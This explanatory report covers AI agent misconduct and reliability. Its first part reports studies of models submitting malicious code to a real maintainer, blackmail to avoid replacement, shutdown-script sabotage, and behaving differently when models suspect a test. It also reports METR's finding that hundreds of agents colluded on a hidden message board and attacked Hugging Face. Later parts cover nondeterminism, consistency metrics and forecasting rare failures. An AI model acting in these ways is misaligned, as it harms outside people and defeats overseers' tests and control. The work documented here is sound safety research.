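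Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the mistaken belief about the maintainer explained the attack. When a long task fills the space available for a prompt, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued the task while another AI model made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

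The researchers tested nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, with 25 attempts at each. The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, and with all 16 it continued the attack in every attempt. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack the maintainer, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

Only the summary changed between versions, so it caused the difference in behaviour. With 25 attempts per version, the true attack rate was probably above 86% with the 16 clarifications and between 3% and 31% with the explicit ban. The ban greatly reduced attacks, but the clarifications had almost no effect, even though they gave facts that should have led Mythos 5 to the same conclusion. However, the summary still listed approaching the maintainer as a next step, so Mythos 5 had to weigh the clarifications against its own plan.

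The researchers tested ten models this way, and the models continued the attack in 42% of all attempts. That figure includes attempts in which the model only prepared for an attack. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they don't show how often a model would start one. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 21% of attempts.

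Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated exercises to study a wider range of situations. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and none involved real systems. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Attempts | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
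|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

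Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays but rarely or never completed one here. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since preparation alone counted as continuing the attack in the replays. A model may also be more likely to continue an attack that its summary describes as under way than to begin one. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same scenario with and without the earlier steps.

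Of the two models that never tried to deliver malicious code, Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 attempts.

### Why the models' judgements did not match their conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues also used the edited summaries to ask the models direct questions. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm real people. When it resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

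The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

One policy can act differently when answering a question than when continuing a task. A question about harm directs the model's attention to harm, but a half-finished task may not. In the replays, models reasoned about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the attempts in which they attacked, depending on the model.

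Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harm may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training. If they are right, the problem resembles the one in CoinRun, where agents behaved well only in the kind of situation they had trained on.

They also suspect that the model's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used these more than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated a 2026 date as a sign that the environment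 was fake, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid, so this one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether Mythos 5 also gives invalid arguments that the maintainer is real.

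The effect of task length is better evidence. The researchers took the 25 attempts with 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task, and it gave more invalid arguments. Yet when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 attempts, evidence for a link in only one, and no net evidence in the rest.

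As the turns increased, the prompt also contained more of the model's own work on the attack, so the number of turns may not be the direct cause. An experiment that added the same number of harmless turns could separate the two effects.

### Signs of being tested

If a model suspects that its surroundings are fake, it may attack a target that it would have left alone had it thought the target was real, so a test could overestimate harmful behaviour. A test could also underestimate harmful behaviour, because a model may be more careful than usual if it suspects that someone is testing whether it behaves well.

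In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to first consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of attempts when it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the comparison does not prove that the conclusion caused the difference.

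Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing a cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions by OpenAI models, such as secretly breaking rules, and altered statements about being tested in the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the altered reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more common when it showed unawareness.

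The same problem makes it hard to interpret the progress in AISI's table. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2% of attempts. Newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often and attacked much less. They may have learned to respect limits or to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the decrease in attacks to better alignment.

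A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so the rate of awareness during the task could lie anywhere between how often the model mentioned a test unprompted and 45%.

In 89% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of attempts, and every other model in under 10%. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% may therefore differ from its rate in a real exercise, though the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

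A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is poor evidence that they are. Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, and recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if it comes with such a statement.

Sometimes the testers provide the false cue themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which testers told Claude models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

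### When other agents are part of the situation

Other agents can also change an agent's situation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must retrieve a flag from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

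METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the same internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Which agents took part seems to depend more on their situation than on their character. The agents that found the board while looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of these could succeed only by breaking the rules.

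Timing also mattered. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Many of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not attack were therefore probably inactive during the attack, though METR does not give a full breakdown.

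Messages from other agents reached each agent through its tools and became part of its prompt, like any other tool result. Developers generally want agents to treat tool results as information and the user's request as the instruction. METR thinks the agents may have taken some messages as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this, but the investigators did not look into it further. Training that was meant to make agents respond to a partner's messages may also have made them respond to messages from unfamiliar agents in ways the developers did not want.

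A few agents acted as coordinators. One of them sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Direct assignments were not the main reason for joining the attack, however. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allowed several reasons for each agent:

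| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that the messages influenced agents mostly by telling them about an opportunity and less often by giving them orders.

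The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity, and no agent did either.

Agents on the board could also restrain each other. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The board was devoted largely to cheating, so the agents applied ethical limits to some actions and not to others.

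An agent's own prospects affected what it would do for the group. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their chances, usually when they had little computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". Such agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, an idea they had taken from the ExploitGym paper. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so much of their behaviour resulted from a false belief about the test.

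METR could not test whether the messages caused agents to join. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model, so the investigators could not replay the tasks without the board. The sharp rise in participation and the agents' stated reasons suggest that the messages mattered, but an impossible task and a large budget may have been necessary too.

The 700 agents were also not independent, because nearly all of them followed the same policy and read many of the same messages. Their agreement is good evidence of how that policy acts in that situation, but much weaker evidence of how another model would act, or how the same model would act alone.

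## Why does an agent act differently when the same task is repeated?

An agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task even though its policy has not changed. Software picks each of a language model's words partly at random, the model's arithmetic can vary with how busy the server is, and websites and programs do not always respond the same way. The agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early difference can change the result. In most studies, agents solve many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others, although one of the newest models has been much more consistent.

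### Random words and rounding errors

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software chooses a language model's next token. Suppose at a temperature of 1 the token "search" has a probability of 60% and "check" has 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0 the software always picks "search".

Attempts can differ even at a temperature of 0, which in theory should make them identical. Computers round the result of each sum, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and get 1,000, then add another 4 and still get 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of sums for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one gets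 the higher probability.

The order of the sums depends partly on other customers' requests. A server handles several requests together as a batch, and it may group the sums differently when the batch size changes with the load on the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation at a temperature of 0 to this effect. The lab rejected the common explanation that parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order (Willison, 2025).

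The lab also rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects them. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a model running the new code gave exactly the same output 1,000 times. The fix made the model 61.5% slower, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after further work.

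*LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single request for repeatable output forces the whole batch through the slower code, which cut the server's throughput by 56% in one test. Its method generates tokens at full speed, then checks them and redoes any that fail. The amount of extra computation then depends on how many requests need repeatable output.

Answers can also vary because providers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change a model's answer even when the server handles one request at a time. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the software running the model changed. Customers would notice that kind of change when a provider switches software, but not from one attempt to the next.

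### Small differences that grow

An agent's surroundings can also change between attempts. A web page may have new content, a search may time out, or a window may take longer to open. The agent then faces a slightly different situation, but a user who repeats a request sees only that the result has changed.

A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that in an agent it can change a database query or another tool call. The tool then returns a different result, which becomes part of the next prompt.

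*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how soon repeated attempts diverge when agents fix problems in real software projects. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, half of the pairs that diverged had done so by the fifth token at a temperature of 1, and by the 56th at a temperature of 0. If the chance of diverging at temperature 0 were the same at every token, it would be about 1.2% per token, and nearly all of these pairs would diverge within 500 tokens, whereas agents often produce many thousands.

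In one example, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0 matched for 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and later broke the program by putting its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task. Most divergences probably matter less, since two attempts can use different words and both succeed.

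Lowering the temperature did not make the agents' scores steadier. Over ten repetitions of the benchmark in one setup, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score was 0.7 percentage points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at 0. Ten repetitions are too few to show that the variation increased, but there is no sign that it fell. DeepSWE-preview solved fewer tasks at the lower temperature (20.4% compared with 31.4%), while Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed. Users of many reasoning models cannot set the temperature.

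### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures show how much repeated attempts differ. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds every time. If the agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Researchers average each measure over all the tasks in a benchmark.

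Suppose agent A solves the same 80 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but they are very different to work with.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

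Outcome consistency, in the last row, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task. It is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between attempts, so the score falls from 1 to 0 as the variance rises to its maximum. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

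Agent B is better for a user who can recognise a correct result and try again after a failure. A user who cannot check the result may prefer agent A, because it always fails the same 20 tasks, which the user can learn to avoid.

Researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts contain only successes, so the usual estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Using 0.8^5 gives 33%, but it overestimates pass^5 on average because the measured rate is partly luck. Outcome consistency has a similar bias in small samples. With five attempts per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

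On the software tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one setup. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Dividing pass^5 by the average success rate gives about a 45% chance that one success will be followed by four more on the same task. The chance is about 77% for the stronger Devstral-2, which had an average success rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

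These differences are hard to see in an overall benchmark score. DeepSWE-preview's score over 500 tasks had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because lucky and unlucky attempts on different tasks largely cancel out.

### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench in which the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model supported that setting.

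The study used twelve measures in all. These are the main ones for consistency, robustness and what the researchers call predictability:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency of actions | Compares how often each type of action appears in different attempts |
| Consistency of order | Counts the changes needed to turn one attempt's sequence of actions into another's |
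| Consistency of resources | e^(−average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities) |
| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |

Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on its first attempt at a task, then searches, edits, reads and tests on its second. Both attempts contain the same actions, so the agent scores 1 for consistency of actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps, so the agent scores 0.5 for consistency of order. An auditor who needs to know how the agent reached its result may care about the order even when both attempts succeed.

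Calibration and discrimination also measure different things. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not distinguish the tasks it failed from those it completed. These figures come from asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task.

Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency. The agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in a different order, and their use of time and computing power varied widely, especially on GAIA.

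To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction. Most agents coped well with the failures and new formats but had more trouble with the paraphrases. Most of the newer models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA. An agent searching the open web has more ways to go wrong after misreading an instruction than one with a short list of airline tools.

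Newer models were better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Models were still often overconfident on τ-bench.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though larger models generally had better calibration and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. Repeated failure may also contribute, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time scores well for consistency. The researchers offer this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

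Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately, even though an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, because models are still far from that point on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since an agent that helps with brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time.

The study used only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and other software might give different results. It included only 26 airline tasks, so each makes up nearly 4% of the score. The low temperature may also have made some agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose tying any claim of reliability to a specific deployment, and withdrawing or retesting the claim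 after important changes to the model, its tools or its permissions.

Newer models may also be more consistent. In the cua-speedrun results, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of 50 computer tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 84% in all five (pass^5), which gives an outcome consistency of about 0.97. These tasks differed from the ones used to test older models, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

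### Why computer-use agents are unreliable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why agents that operate a desktop computer are inconsistent. It uses OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary programs and websites. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

When the randomness was removed from three smaller models, using a temperature of 0 and arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still solved some tasks on only some attempts. A model set up this way gives the same output for the same input, so the remaining differences probably began in the computer it was operating,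 perhaps in what the screen showed at a given moment.

The researchers then tested three stronger models with changes to the screen, the instructions and the feedback. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three attempts.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
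| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

In the second row, only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Clearer instructions helped all three models, which suggests that some of the inconsistency came from the tasks. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the scoring program accepts only one, an agent can fail by choosing the other.

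The clearer instructions also raised the average success rate, so not all of the improvement is in consistency. After one success, GPT-5 had about a 79% chance of succeeding twice more with the original instructions and about an 85% chance with the clearer ones. This chance rose from 87% to 92% for Claude but stayed at about 70% for Kimi. Clearer wording therefore helped Kimi solve more tasks without making it more consistent. The researchers also used the scoring program to write the new instructions, so they could state exactly what it checked. An ordinary user might not think to include those details.

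Agents can also vary because they choose a different plan each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used each model's earlier attempts to write a plan for later ones, then revised it once. Compared with runs using the clearer instructions, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. For Claude, it fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan and recovered to 66.2% with the revised one. The method relied on knowing which earlier attempts had succeeded, which a user often won't know.

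### Systematic and erratic failures

An agent that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. The same mistake every time could mean that training has taught the agent the wrong aim. Erratic mistakes look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting error into bias and variance:

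error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4. Both have the same error, and the difference is in what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

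This is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues gave the same trained model each question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, so their variance measures differences between attempts. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times, which measures differences between training runs. On the multiple-choice tests, each prompt also contained a different random set of example questions, so some of the measured variance came from changes in the prompt.

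For multiple-choice questions, they used a KL-divergence version of the formula. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the average divergence between that average and the model's individual answers. For software tasks, they recorded which tests the agent's code passed on each attempt.

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

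Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

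Averaging several answers reduces erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues combined answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1, and error-incoherence (variance's share of the total error) falls from 80% to 50%. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

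In their revised summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They still consider training a model towards a badly chosen goal a serious problem, because such a model could fail consistently.

### Objections to the hot mess study

Critics object that the proportion of a model's errors that are erratic doesn't show how many errors it makes. Suppose a small model always gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and slips on the other 70 one time in ten. It averages 37 errors per 100 answers, and 7 of them (19%) are slips. A larger model always gets 5 questions wrong and slips on the rest one time in twenty. It averages about 10 errors, and about half of them are slips. The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but a greater share of its errors are erratic. Hägele and colleagues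 say they mainly wanted to know what errors look like, and that their measure separates this from how often errors happen.

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed how strongly accuracy affects the measure. When a model picks a single option on each attempt, error-incoherence is roughly

answers that differ from the model's most common answer / answers that differ from the correct one.

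A model that gives the correct answer eight times out of nine scores 1, as if it were completely erratic. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125, even though both models gave their most common answer equally often. The score therefore tends to rise as models become more accurate, even if their answers vary less.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families. The two studies are compatible, because larger models change their answers less often but slips can still make up a larger share of their remaining errors. The original result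 is therefore poor evidence that larger models behave more erratically overall.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the result, and the similar accuracy makes the problem Graham and colleagues found an unlikely explanation too.

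The comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A long argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A likely explanation is that models reason longer when they are unsure, and that this uncertainty also makes their answers vary.

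A model can also vary its answers without making an error. Graham and colleagues say that a coherent model might contradict itself because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They cite a study in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Other researchers later found that this behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

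Graham and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by writing 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means that all 20 answers took the same position. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. That version also did worse at school maths, so general damage from the fine-tuning may explain part of the difference.

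A smaller experiment repeatedly asked models 20 questions in three wordings each, for example with a promised tip or a threat. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, several times more of the variation came from repeating the same wording than from changing it. The questions were short, however, and an agent on a long task has many more chances to go off course.

The hot mess study's tests may not detect deliberate misconduct. Hägele and colleagues would count the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal as bias, but only if it appeared during a test. A model that behaved well on every test but badly in one rare situation the tests didn't cover would show no bias. Their method also needs a known correct answer, and they accept that it reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals.

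How consistently an agent behaves can depend heavily on where the repeated attempts begin. Claude Mythos 5 showed no misconduct in most attempts at the original exercise, but it misbehaved consistently when researchers restarted it in the middle of the attack. Restarting it from many points along one attempt would show when the outcome stopped depending on chance.

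## How well can an agent's actions be forecast?

Forecasts are most reliable when they estimate how often a known model will do something in conditions like those of its tests. They are less reliable if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, if the task is new, or if developers retrain the model. In 2026 OpenAI compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what happened after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, but one was 21 times too low.

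### Frequencies from repeated tests

The simplest forecast is that an agent will fail as often as it did in testing. If it failed in 50 of 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%.

An agent with no observed failures may still have a true failure rate above zero. An agent with failure rate p completes n independent attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses.

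Testers can also use the rule to work out how many attempts they need. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean results. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes more evidence, since even 458 clean results shift the odds only tenfold towards the lower rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for measuring how often agents cause damage, uses the rule of three to set a sample size of a few hundred attempts per condition. Looser standards need fewer attempts. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 episodes without a failure are enough for 90% confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time.

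Testing alone cannot establish very low error rates. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

All these numbers depend on the attempts being independent. Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks ten times each, and the agent succeeds every time. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on its failure rate for new tasks of the same kind is 3%, not 0.3%. Most agents are less extreme, but GPT-6 Astra came close in the cua-speedrun results, where about 94% of the variance was between tasks. Its 250 attempts at 50 tasks give about as much information as 53 attempts at 53 different tasks.

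Published results also count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares safety results that developers reported as zero or near zero. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. A reader can't simply apply the rule of three to these counts.

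### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

A popular model answers billions of requests a day, so it will sometimes do things that never happened in a test of a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such behaviour. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even though one has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

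The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the share of queries scoring above ψ often follows a simple rule when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds is then

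Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and converting it back gives a probability of e^(−e^(−Q(n))). This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. Suppose p is 0.01% for 100 queries and 0.1% for 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 2.25, and once more gives 1.69, so the forecast for p is about 0.6% for 10,000 queries and 2.1% for 100,000.

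Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this total risk and the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer exceeds a given threshold.

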